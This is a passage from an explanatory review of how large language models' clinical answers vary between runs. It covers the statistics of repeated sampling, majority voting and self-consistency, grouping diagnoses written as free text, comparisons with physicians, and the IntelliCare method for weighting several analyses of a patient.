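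| Model | Average score | Spread between runs (standard deviation) | Dangerous answers out of 162 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.89 | 1.36 | 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13.80 | 1.0–1.1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.12 | 1.0–1.1 | 5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.90 | 2.69 | 12 |
| Grok 4 | 12.65 | 1.0–1.1 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 11.53 | 1.0–1.1 | 11 |

GPT-5.1 had a middling average score, close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but its scores for the same case varied more than twice as much. In one case, GPT-5.1's scores differed by 11 points out of a possible 12.

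Some of the spread comes from the scoring, because the two physicians often disagreed about the same answer. By a rough calculation from their published disagreement, scoring alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 0.9. That might explain much of the variation in the other five models, but not GPT-5.1's 2.69.

Dangerous answers usually did not recur when a model was asked the same question again. Of the 324 combinations of model and case, 34 produced at least one dangerous answer in three runs, but only three produced one every time. GPT-5.1 gave 12 dangerous answers, each to a different case. If Liu and colleagues had asked each question only once, they would have found about 15 of the 34 on average.

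One patient, a 76-year-old man, had weakness on one side and slurred speech, which looked like a stroke. The real cause was a tear in the wall of his aorta, and one clue was that his blood pressure differed between his arms. Drugs that prevent clotting can kill a patient with this condition. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the two safest models overall, each reasoned correctly in two runs but recommended such drugs in the third.

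Each model gave so few dangerous answers that the order of the three worst models may be due to chance. The difference between the two safest models (1.5% of answers were dangerous) and the other four (6.0%) is more reliable. Those two also had the highest average scores, so the average was some indication of safety, but it did not reveal the problem in the case of the man with the torn aorta.

### Stable averages and changing verdicts

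A model's average score can stay almost the same between runs while its individual answers change, because answers that become wrong are offset by others that become right. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025) asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and counted a model as consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times. On general-knowledge questions at temperature 1, the small Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 61.6% correct, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points across the ten rounds. But it was consistent on only half of the questions, compared with 79% at temperature 0.3.

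Larger models were much more consistent. Llama 3.3 70B was consistent on 98% of the same questions at a temperature of 0.3 and on 94% at temperature 1. *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests that also included MedQA, small models were typically consistent on 50% to 85% of questions. Medium-sized models, with 50 to 80 billion parameters, again appeared much more consistent. However, answers to multiple-choice questions have far less room to vary than treatment plans do.

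The same cancelling occurs in decisions about treatment. Ashrafi and Daneshjou (2026), in *From Mutation to Medication*, asked models whether a given drug was suitable for a cancer with a particular mutation. In 312 of the cases, an expert-curated database lists the mutation as making the tumor resistant to the drug, so by that standard a model that endorses the drug is wrong. Four models answered each case three times at temperature 1:

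| Model | Cases in which it endorsed the drug, runs 1, 2 and 3 | Cases with the same verdict in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4%, 32.7%, 34.3% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o | 52.9%, 52.2%, 51.9% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.2%, 72.1%, 72.1% | 80.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.3%, 47.1%, 43.9% | 80.8% |

GPT-4o's verdict on the drug changed at least once across three runs in 76 of the 312 cases, and any two runs disagreed on about 51 cases on average. The number of endorsements barely changed (165, 163 and 162) because nearly as many verdicts switched from no to yes as from yes to no. An auditor who wanted to know GPT-4o's overall error rate could rely on one run, but the answer a doctor got about a single patient would depend on the run in about a quarter of these cases.

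Totals for more recent models need the same caution. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models support their clinical claims with exact quotations. GPT-5.4 scored 98.3%, 98.2% and 98.4% for verbatim quotation in three rounds. With these scores, the same few claims could have failed every time, or different ones could have failed in each round.

### Why repeated answers are not independent data

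Researchers can easily collect thousands of repeated answers from a model, but treating each one as new evidence can mislead. Gallo, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Establishing best practices in large language model research* by reanalysing an earlier study of whether GPT-3.5 favoured prestigious universities when it reviewed summaries of medical research. The earlier study paired each of 30 summaries with each of 30 university names and asked for a decision 250 times per pair, giving 225,000 decisions. GPT-3.5 accepted 38.4% of summaries with a top-tier university, 37.5% with a middle-tier one and 36.7% with a low-tier one. These small differences are highly significant if every decision counts as independent (P < 0.001 for top against middle).

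But the 250 decisions on one combination resemble each other. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures how much: it is the share of the total variation that lies between combinations and not between repeated runs of the same one. With $m$ runs per combination, the variance of an overall average is larger than it would be for independent data by a factor called the design effect:

$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

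Dividing $m$ by $D$ gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would carry as much information. If $\rho$ is 0, the runs are unrelated and all $m$ count. If $\rho$ is 1, every run repeats the first and together they count as one. Gallo and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.69, so for 250 runs

$$D = 1 + 249 \times 0.69 \approx 172.8$$

and the effective sample size is 250 / 172.8, or about 1.45. Most of the gain comes from the first few runs:

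| Runs per combination | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.76 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 7.21 | 1.39 |
| 250 | 172.8 | 1.45 |

No number of runs can raise the effective size above 1/0.69, which is also about 1.45.

Gallo and colleagues then used a statistical model in which each summary and each university has its own tendency towards acceptance. The estimated advantage of a top-tier university over a middle-tier one hardly changed, from an odds ratio of 1.04 to 1.07. But the 95% confidence interval widened from 1.02–1.06 to 0.95–1.22, and the P value rose to 0.27. Because the interval now included 1, which means no difference, the result no longer gave evidence of bias.

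This doesn't show that GPT-3.5 was unbiased, because Gallo and colleagues calculated that, with this much correlation, a study of similar size would detect a five-percentage-point difference only 33% of the time. A better test would have needed more summaries, and probably more universities, but not more runs.

Replying to earlier criticism, the original researchers had argued that repeated answers might count as independent samples because models are complex and partly random. They are right in the narrow sense that each run of a fixed prompt is a separate random draw. 250 runs therefore measure very precisely how often GPT-3.5 accepts that summary, but they show almost nothing about how it would treat a different one. Likewise, repeated runs on one patient's record can show how uncertain a model's answer is for that patient, but a claim about patients in general requires more patients.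 Landon and colleagues collected 120 answers, which covered only four patients.

The high correlation probably extends beyond GPT-3.5 and beyond peer review. Gallo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 in data on medical diagnosis, even though the answers came from five different prompts. The cancer results of Ashrafi and Daneshjou imply values of roughly 0.67 to 0.83.

### Variation among physicians

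Landon and colleagues wrote in an article for Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that six clinicians would probably also have disagreed about the four cases in their study, though they did not ask any. In the study, they suggest that models reflect the ambiguity of such decisions much as clinicians do.

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues tested a similar question in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) and found otherwise. They wrote 50 dilemmas in which two recommendations are both medically reasonable but favour different values, such as keeping a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will or letting them go home. Twenty-five physicians each answered every case once, and 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered every case ten times at temperature 1.

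Chandak and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all the answers are the same and 1 when they split evenly. The physicians' median was 0.855, equivalent to a split of 18 to 7. For 11 of the 12 models the median was 0, so each gave the same answer all ten times on at least half of the cases. A model's answers were no more likely to vary on the cases that divided the physicians most (the correlation between the two averaged −0.005 across models). A doctor therefore cannot infer from a model's consistency that colleagues would agree with its answer.

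These models answered much more consistently than those Landon and colleagues tested, although both studies used finely balanced decisions. This is probably partly because these models are newer. Chandak and colleagues also wrote their cases to rule out an obvious third option and to state the patient's or family's wishes, so the models had to assume less.

*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 137 primary care physicians surveyed in 2017. The physicians had rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to discuss each of about a dozen preventive services with two patients. To imitate a group of doctors, the researchers gave each model 137 invented physician profiles that differed in age, sex, experience and type of practice. The models' ratings still varied less than the physicians'. For a visit with only five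 minutes available for prevention, the median standard deviation was about 0.5 for the models and 1.3 to 1.4 for the physicians. For a longer visit, it was about 0.4 for the models and 0.8 to 0.9 for the physicians.

Neither comparison shows that a model is more consistent than a doctor, because the physicians' figures measure differences between people, while each model's figures measure differences between one system's repeated answers. The equivalent human test would be to give the same physician the same case again some weeks later, which neither study did.

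If 25 physicians are divided over a decision, a patient can find one who favours either course, but if they all rely on one model, every patient may get the same recommendation. In the survey with short visits, 38% of the physicians said they would probably discuss lifestyle measures such as diet and exercise, compared with 8.8% of the simulated physicians. Several models chose services that add more years of life per service than the physicians' choices, but they also left out advice on diet and exercise more uniformly than the physicians did.

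## Majority voting over repeated answers from one model

Because a model's answer may change between runs, a doctor can ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice*, a tutorial for clinicians, recommends submitting a prompt three to five times. In its example, four of five runs rate a heart-failure patient's risk of returning to hospital as high, and the tutorial treats this agreement as a reason for more confidence in the rating. It also warns that a consensus may reflect only the model's bias.

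Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) applied majority voting to arithmetic and common-sense questions in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, and the method became known as self-consistency. They had each model write out its reasoning before answering, sampled 40 responses per question and kept the most common final answer. They hypothesized that different lines of correct reasoning reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model had given its own response did no better (74.1%).

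The 56.5% came from single responses at a temperature of zero. Each such response follows only one line of reasoning, which may not reach the same answer as most others would. Voting over several sampled responses can therefore be more accurate, even though both methods are meant to find the model's most likely answer.

### The steps

1. Send the same prompt $k$ times with sampling on, each time in a new session so that no run can draw on an earlier answer.
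2. Reduce each response to a category, such as an option letter, "yes" or "no", or the name of a disease.
3. Count the responses in each category.
4. Choose the category with the highest count.
5. If several categories share the highest count, apply a rule fixed in advance.

If $a_i$ is the category of run $i$, the chosen answer is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

The bracket equals 1 when run $i$ gave the answer $a$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of runs that gave $a$. Despite the name, the winner doesn't need more than half of the votes. Four out of ten are enough if every other answer has fewer.

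The number of runs depends mostly on cost. One radiology safety benchmark, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), used 20 samples for most models but only three for DeepSeek-R1, which writes long reasoning before it answers.

Some responses contain no usable answer. Researchers can drop them before counting, score them as wrong or count them as a separate category. The choice can matter a great deal. In a study of small medical models described below, Meditron3-8B so often failed to commit to an option at temperature 1 that "no valid answer" won the vote on 71 of 91 questions.

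An odd number of runs prevents ties when there are two options, but with three or more, five votes can still split two, two and one. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026), in *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, broke ties at random. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system for assigning billing codes that takes the lowest of the tied values, so the votes 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 give 2. If higher numbers stand for more complex visits, this rule will tend to cause underbilling.

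Clinical users can also leave a tied vote unresolved. *LLM-Assisted Interpretation of Kinematic Gait Data in Children with Cerebral Palsy* ran each case three times, with three possible decisions per item, and recorded an item as inconclusive if all three runs differed. This seems the best rule for a decision about a patient, because a doctor would want to know that no answer was more common than the others.

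### Grouping answers written as free text

Wang and colleagues noted that their method needs a fixed set of answers, or else a good way to tell whether two texts agree. Diagnoses in free text have no fixed set. Suppose a model diagnoses a man with chest pain in ten runs (the counts are invented):

| Diagnosis as written | Runs |
|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 4 |
| Myocardial infarction | 3 |
| STEMI | 2 |
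| Heart attack | 1 |

If only identical texts count as the same answer, pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) wins by four votes to three. But "heart attack" is the everyday name for myocardial infarction, and merging the two produces a tie at four votes each. If STEMI, a type of heart attack with a particular pattern on the heart tracing, is merged as well, heart attack wins with six votes.

Exact matching is simple and transparent, but it is unreliable for real diagnoses. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) studied whether models change a diagnosis to suit the patient's beliefs. To decide whether two diagnoses were the same, the researchers first looked up both names in UMLS, a large collection of medical vocabularies that lists synonyms. On a set of unusually specific diagnoses, UMLS could resolve only 31% to 80% of the names. Comparing the remaining names as plain text would have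 made GPT-5.6 Luna appear to change its diagnosis 22.2 percentage points more often than it did.

Mapping each answer to a medical code lets anyone check the result. In a typical procedure, described in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, software standardizes spelling, plurals and acronyms, then looks for the result among the synonyms in SNOMED CT, a widely used clinical terminology. When no synonym fits, software has to estimate which code is nearest. In *H-DDx* (2025), the best similarity software put the right code first for 71.3% of 101 diagnoses that clinicians had coded by hand. Having a language model choose among the top candidates raised this to 93.1%, and the remaining errors all fell in the right parent category.

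Software can also group answers by similarity instead of by codes. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, took the diagnoses from ten runs per patient and went through them from the most to the least frequent. Each diagnosis joined the first existing group to which its cosine similarity was at least 0.85, or started a new group. This method handles names that no vocabulary lists, but a loose threshold would merge some different diseases and a strict one would split some synonyms. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, two wordings of the same bacterial liver abscess were only 0.037 apart on one distance measure, but some different, clinically adjacent diseases were also less than 0.15 apart.

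A language model acting as judge can take context into account. In *EarlyDx* (2026), a Qwen model matched generated diagnoses to recorded ones, and its count of matches agreed with a manual review in 94 of 100 sampled cases. In *Ontology- and LLM-based data harmonization for federated learning in healthcare*, GPT-4o and a doctor agreed on 92% of 1,401 pairs of terms. In 98 of the 116 disagreements, GPT-4o accepted a match that the doctor rejected. Only 27 of those 98 pairs were different diseases, while in 57 one term was narrower than the other, like STEMI and heart attack. But the researchers who tested Meditron3-8B planned to have GPT-4o classify the responses and gave up because its judgments were inconsistent.

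People don't always agree on such matches either. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* cites a study of 80 difficult published cases in which two people scoring a model's diagnoses agreed on only 66% of the scores. Matching is difficult partly because the right level of detail depends on the decision. The man with chest pain needs an ambulance whichever type of heart attack he has, so the software should merge all three names. A cardiologist deciding whether to open the artery at once needs STEMI kept separate. It makes sense to choose the level of detail before counting, since in this example it determines which answer wins.

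### Averaging numerical estimates

When the answers are numbers, such as the expected length of a hospital stay, users can average them instead of voting. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single run's error across patients, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of two runs on the same patient. If the errors were independent, the average of $k$ runs would have a variance of $\sigma^2/k$. Multiplying this by the design effect from the previous section, $1 + (k-1)\rho$, gives:

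$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{e}) = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{k}$$

More runs shrink only the second term. The first is the part of the error that every run on that patient repeats, for example because the model gives too little weight to the patient's kidney disease. If single estimates have a standard deviation of 4 days, averaging has these effects:

| Correlation between runs | 1 run | 5 runs | 20 runs | Unlimited runs |
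|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 days | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 days | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 4.0 days | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

With a correlation of 0.5 between runs, averaging five runs achieves about three quarters of the improvement that unlimited runs would. With a correlation of 0.9, averaging improves almost nothing. The formula also leaves out any error that is the same for all patients, and averaging doesn't change that error.

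### Voting between two options

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability $p$ in each run. A vote of five is correct if three, four or five runs are correct, which happens with probability

$$P_5 = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

For $p = 0.9$ this is 0.073 + 0.328 + 0.590 = 0.991. For $p = 0.3$ it is 0.132 + 0.028 + 0.002, or about 0.163. Voting makes the model better on questions it usually gets right and worse on questions it usually gets wrong:

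| Chance that one run is correct | 1 run | 5 votes | 15 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.0% | 99.1% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 70.0% | 83.7% | 95.0% |
| 30% | 30.0% | 16.3% | 5.0% |
| Equal mix of 90% and 30% | 60.0% | 57.7% | 52.5% |

The model in the last row is right 60% of the time, yet voting makes it less accurate. If it had a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, five votes would raise its accuracy to 68.3%. Average accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether voting will help.

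Accuracy can also rise with a few votes and then fall as more are added. If a model answers half the questions correctly 85% of the time and the other half 45% of the time, five votes raise its overall accuracy from 65.0% to 69.0%, because accuracy on the easy questions rises faster than accuracy on the hard ones falls. With unlimited votes, overall accuracy would drop to 50%, because the model would get every easy question right and every hard one wrong.

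With more than two options, a correct answer can win with well under half of the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right only 30% of the time but whose wrong answers are scattered. If seven wrong diagnoses get 10% each, a vote over many samples will find the right one, but if one wrong diagnosis gets 45%, the vote will nearly always pick that instead. The guide also claims that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples, which is true only where the correct answer is the most common one. As samples are added, voting converges on the model's most common answer, right or wrong, so its accuracy approaches the share of cases in which that answer is right.

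Voting reliably makes answers more repeatable, which was the stated purpose of the billing system. If a model recommends admission in 80% of runs, two single runs disagree 32% of the time, but two separate votes of five disagree only 11% of the time. The benefit is smaller when the model is nearly undecided. At 60%, disagreement falls only from 48% to 43%. These figures are the same whether or not the patient should be admitted, so they measure repeatability, not accuracy.

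### Results on medical questions

Voting entered medical AI with Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, the paper that introduced Google's Med-PaLM. They voted over 11 responses from a related model, Flan-PaLM 540B. Their headline comparison was between the vote and a single answer without written reasoning, so it mixed the effect of voting with that of reasoning. They also reported results for a single answer with reasoning, which allows a fairer comparison:

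| Test | One answer, no reasoning | One answer with reasoning | Vote over 11 reasoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 60.3% | 60.3% | 67.6% |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 56.5% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| PubMedQA (questions about a research abstract) | 79.0% | 77.2% | 75.2% |

Voting over reasoned answers added 7.3 points on MedQA and 4.0 on MedMCQA. On PubMedQA it lowered the score by 2.0 points, which is 10 of the 500 questions and may be chance. The best model mentioned earlier already answers 96.9% of MedQA questions correctly, so voting could add at most about three points there.

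More recent evidence comes from smaller models that a hospital could run on its own computers. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula, who published in September 2026, tested five of Google's Gemma models, two of them versions trained on medical data and named MedGemma. They used MIRAGE, a collection of 7,663 biomedical questions, and 655 questions from Israel's 2022 exams for specialists. The vote was over five reasoned answers:

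| Model | MIRAGE: direct answer | MIRAGE: one reasoned answer | MIRAGE: vote | Exam: one reasoned answer | Exam: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 59.9% | 61.7% | 76.9% | 54.5% | 57.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 55.3% | 58.4% | 61.2% | 53.6% | 52.1% |
| MedGemma 4B | 47.2% | 46.6% | 49.2% | 36.9% | 37.0% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 44.1% | 40.2% | 41.7% | 34.0% | 37.6% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 34.6% | 27.7% | 27.3% | 21.5% | 31.2% |

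MedGemma 27B gained 15 points on MIRAGE, far more than any other gain there, which implies that many of its errors did not recur from run to run. On the exam, the same model gained less than 3 points, within the margin of error of about 4. The benefit of voting can therefore vary between question sets for the same model. The single reasoned answers used a temperature of 0.2 and the votes used 0.7, so the difference between them isn't due to voting alone.

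The measured benefit of voting also depends on the baseline. On PubMedQA with the abstract supplied, MedGemma 4B scored 73.1% when it answered directly, 56.2% when asked to reason, and 74.3% with voting over reasoned answers. Most of the gain from voting therefore recovered accuracy lost by asking the model to reason. On MIRAGE, the two smallest models were more accurate with one direct answer than with a vote over five reasoned ones.

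The same amount of computing could also go into one longer answer. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula made the models keep reflecting until they had written roughly 1,000 words. MedGemma 27B then scored 80.1% on MIRAGE, 3 points above the vote. When the model had the relevant abstract, however, long reflection lowered its score to 70.1%, compared with 75.2% for the vote. The model could abandon a correct answer during a single long response, whereas separate runs did not all make that mistake.

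Voting had small or mixed effects in other clinical tests. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, it significantly improved only one of four models. In *Large Language Model Adaptation Strategies in Speech-Based Cognitive Screening*, voting at temperature zero lowered the scores of two small models on one set of recordings and left a third unchanged. On a second set, it raised the scores of two of the three.

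Voting on free-text diagnoses has done worse. Tamo and colleagues asked eight open models for up to five heart diagnoses for each of 1,000 intensive-care patients. They scored the top three diagnoses with F1, which falls when a model names wrong diagnoses or misses right ones. Voting over ten runs lowered the score for seven of the eight models, by 2.0 to 5.5 points. Llama-3.3-70B's score, for example, dropped from 51.3 to 46.8.

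It is hard to say how much of this was due to voting. The model produced the voted answers at a temperature of 0.9 and the single answers at 0.7, and the grouping by similarity may have merged distinct heart diseases with similar names. Patients in intensive care often have several diagnoses at once, and voting favours those that appear in most runs, such as a common background condition, over a more specific one that appears in only some. An experiment that kept the temperature fixed and had doctors check the groups could separate these explanations.

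### Votes for a wrong answer

The arithmetic predicts that voting will fail where a model leans towards one wrong answer. D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models*, provide a clinical test. They gave small medical models 91 questions from a self-assessment programme for specialists in children's hormonal disorders, each with five options. The four best models answered every question ten times at each of three temperatures. The table counts the questions on which all ten runs chose the same option:

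| Model | Temperature 0.3: all correct | Temperature 0.3: all wrong | Temperature 1: all correct | Temperature 1: all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 14 | 11 | 10 | 4 |
| Diabetica-7B | 13 | 16 | 3 | 7 |
| Diabetica-o1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Meditron3-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a temperature of 0.3, Diabetica-7B gave the same answer in every run on 29 questions, and that answer was wrong on 16 of them. Majority voting could not have corrected those 16 errors, and ten more runs would almost certainly not have helped. The models tested were only 30% to 35% accurate on a single run at temperature zero, so these proportions are weak evidence about larger models.

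Raising the temperature can make a model less likely to repeat the same wrong answer, but it can also reduce agreement on correct answers. For HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, unanimous errors fell from 11 to 4, while unanimous correct answers fell only from 14 to 10. For Diabetica-7B, unanimous correct answers fell faster than unanimous errors. Users would have to test their own model on questions with known answers to find out which pattern it follows.

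A specialist also reviewed 12 of HuatuoGPT-o1-8B's wrong explanations, which the model had preferred to the official ones. Only two contained false statements. More often, the model had overlooked laboratory results that would have immediately led a doctor to consider or rule out a diagnosis. D'Amario and colleagues take this as a sign of systematic rather than random error. Majority voting can't correct such an error if the model overlooks the same laboratory value in every run.

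A larger experiment, though not a clinical one, measured how often voting does harm. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics with four options each. Two small models answered each question at least 64 times. Bahuguna then compared the expected accuracy of a single answer with that of a vote over 64:

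| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one answer | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy of a vote over 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting made both models worse on most questions but slightly better on average. Four invented questions show how this can happen. On three of them, a model gives the correct answer in 15% of runs and one particular wrong answer in most of the others. On the fourth, it gives the correct answer in 40% of runs and each of three wrong answers in 20%. A single run is right about 21% of the time on average. A vote over very many runs gets only the fourth question right, so its accuracy is 25%.

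The sizes of the gains and losses also fit the theory. An answer that a model gives more than half the time will win a large vote. The correct answer can therefore lose only if the model gives it less than half the time, so voting can't lower accuracy on a question by much more than 50 percentage points. On a question with four options, the correct answer can win with just over 25% of the votes, which raises accuracy by almost 75 points.

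Bahuguna's title makes voting sound less useful than it was. Voting raised average accuracy, which is the measure that should matter to someone who doesn't know in advance which questions a model tends to get wrong. But the gain was small for 64 times the computation. On the 151 questions that Bahuguna had set aside for the main test, Qwen's accuracy was 31.8% both with and without voting.

Voting does not help on every question. Perfectly choosing the number of votes for each one would have raised accuracy 14 to 17 points above that of a single answer, though Bahuguna estimates that 10 to 14 points is more realistic. Bahuguna tried asking eight times, accepting the leading answer if at least three quarters of the runs agreed, and otherwise voting over all 64 runs. This saved computation but was no more accurate than always voting. Even when at least three quarters of the 64 runs agreed,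 the leading answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

Llama's accuracy on single answers was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so Qwen is the better evidence. Neither model was built to reason at length. Bahuguna tried to test three models that were, but the attempts failed because of cost and access problems. The harm was also less common in biology, the subject closest to medicine (36.8% of questions for Qwen), though the 19 biology questions are too few to show much. The percentages may be quite different for a current model on clinical questions, but the mechanism should be the same wherever such a model has a preferred wrong answer.

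### Correct diagnoses that lose the vote

Majority voting removes rare answers, which is often what a doctor wants. In the emergency cases that Liu and colleagues graded, 44 of 972 single answers (4.5%) were dangerous. Judging from their totals, only 7 of the 324 combinations of model and case produced a dangerous answer in at least two of three runs, so a vote that always followed the majority would have been dangerous about 2.2% of the time. This estimate is rough, because two safe treatment plans may differ too much to count as one answer. Still, it suggests that a vote of three could have roughly halved the rate of dangerous answers. For example, it could have removed the clot-preventing drugs that two models each recommended in one of three runs for the man with a torn aorta.

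Majority voting also removes a correct diagnosis that a model reaches only occasionally. In *Learning to Make Rare and Complex Diagnoses With Generative AI Assistance*, Abdullahi, Singh and Eickhoff (2024) tested July 2023 versions of GPT-4, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard on 30 difficult published cases. They presented each case as an open question, a multiple-choice question and a list to rank, then took the majority answer of the three. They therefore combined answers to different prompts from one model rather than repeated answers to the same prompt.

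GPT-4 diagnosed an acute hepatitis E infection only when the question was open, and the same was true of Bard with milk-alkali syndrome, a disorder caused by taking too much calcium. ChatGPT-3.5 diagnosed a case of Addison's disease only when the question was multiple choice. Each correct diagnosis got one vote out of three, so the majority rule could not select it. Compared with each model's best single prompt, voting across all 30 cases raised GPT-4's accuracy from 47% to 50%, left ChatGPT-3.5's at 43% and lowered Bard's from 47% to 43%. Each of those changes amounts to a single patient. The best single prompt was a strict baseline, since nobody would have known beforehand which prompt was best.

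Repeating one prompt has the same effect. Suppose a model names the correct rare disease in 20% of runs and the same common disease in the other 80%. The chance that the rare disease appears at least once in ten runs is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} = 0.89$$

but the chance that it gets six or more votes is only 0.6%. The ten analyses would usually contain the right diagnosis, and the vote would almost always discard it. Increasing the number of runs makes both more certain.

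A user can still benefit from repeated runs by reporting every diagnosis with its count, instead of only the most common one. This makes the list longer and adds more wrong entries, and a doctor can't investigate everything that appears in one run out of ten. The longer list is worth having when the disease is dangerous and the check is easy. If only one of three runs had listed the torn aorta, a vote would have dropped it, while a doctor who saw it on the list could have started by comparing the blood pressure in the patient's two arms.

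## Weighting several analyses of a patient to predict outcomes

Majority voting works on answers that software can sort into categories. A long analysis of a patient's condition rarely fits into one category, and reducing it to "high risk" discards most of its content. IntelliCare, which Yu and colleagues published in August 2024, uses the whole text. It converts several analyses into numbers, gives some analyses more weight than others, and adds the result to a conventional model that predicts the patient's outcome.

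### How IntelliCare obtains its analyses

The conventional model, or EHR model, is a neural network trained on coded hospital records. It turns a patient's codes into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the patient, and predicts an outcome from that list. It learns what a code means only from the patients who have it, so it learns little about rare codes. Yu and colleagues wanted a language model to supply the missing medical knowledge. They expected the language model's analyses to be vague, because it would lack information on what usually happens to similar patients, and to differ from run to run.

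To make the analyses less vague, IntelliCare first groups the patients into cohorts according to the codes they share. If one patient has 10 codes, another has 14 and they share 6, their similarity is 2 × 6 / (10 + 14) = 0.5. A program called UMAP uses these similarities to place the patients on a simplified map, and a Gaussian mixture model finds clusters on the map. The clusters can overlap, so a patient may belong to one with a probability of 71% and to another with 17%. Only patients in the training data shape the clusters, so information about the test patients doesn't leak into them.

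The prompt lists the patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures and drugs. It then gives statistics for every cohort the patient has a more than 5% probability of belonging to, including the average length of stay, the share of patients readmitted within 30 days and the share who died at their next admission. It ends with an instruction to write a short summary and a risk assessment. LLaMA-3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, answered this prompt eight times for each patient.

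Yu and colleagues show how adding cohort statistics to the prompt changed a model's predictions for a 44-year-old man in intensive care with bleeding in the gut. Without the statistics, the model predicted a "prolonged hospital stay" and a "high risk" of readmission. With them, it predicted a stay "likely exceeding 12 days" and a readmission risk "likely exceeding 57%". He stayed 15 days and was readmitted within 30 days. The 12 days and 57% are the averages of his most probable cohort, copied from the prompt, though Yu and colleagues consider the second analysis more reliable because it contains numbers. If every run copies these averages, the analyses will look more consistent without containing more knowledge about him.

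### How it weights them

A separate language model converts each analysis into an embedding. Let $h$ be the patient's embedding from the EHR model and $z_k$ the embedding of analysis $k$. IntelliCare computes a match score $s_k$ and turns it into a weight $\alpha_k$ between 0 and 1:

$$s_k = \frac{(Qh)\cdot(Kz_k)}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_k}}$$

$Q$ and $K$ are tables of numbers that training adjusts. They convert the two embeddings into lists of the same length $d$. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The second formula is the sigmoid function.

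Many systems would use softmax here, which makes the weights add up to 1 even if all eight analyses are useless. The sigmoid weights each analysis separately, so it can give all of them a low weight. If every analysis had a match score of −3, for example, softmax would give each a weight of 0.125, while the sigmoid would give each 0.047.

The other weight comes from perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the language model was while it wrote. If the model gave each of the $n$ tokens it chose a probability $q_i$, the perplexity $p$ and the weight $\beta$ are

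$$p = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln q_i\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\ln p}$$

If every token had a probability of 80%, the perplexity would be 1/0.8 = 1.25 and the weight 1/0.223 = 4.48. Here are both weights for three invented analyses of one patient:

| Analysis | Match score | Sigmoid weight | Perplexity | Perplexity weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "critical, likely to return" | 2.0 | 0.88 | 1.50 | 2.47 |
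| B: "complex, needs monitoring" | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.25 | 4.48 |
| C: "stable, routine follow-up" | −1.5 | 0.18 | 2.00 | 1.44 |

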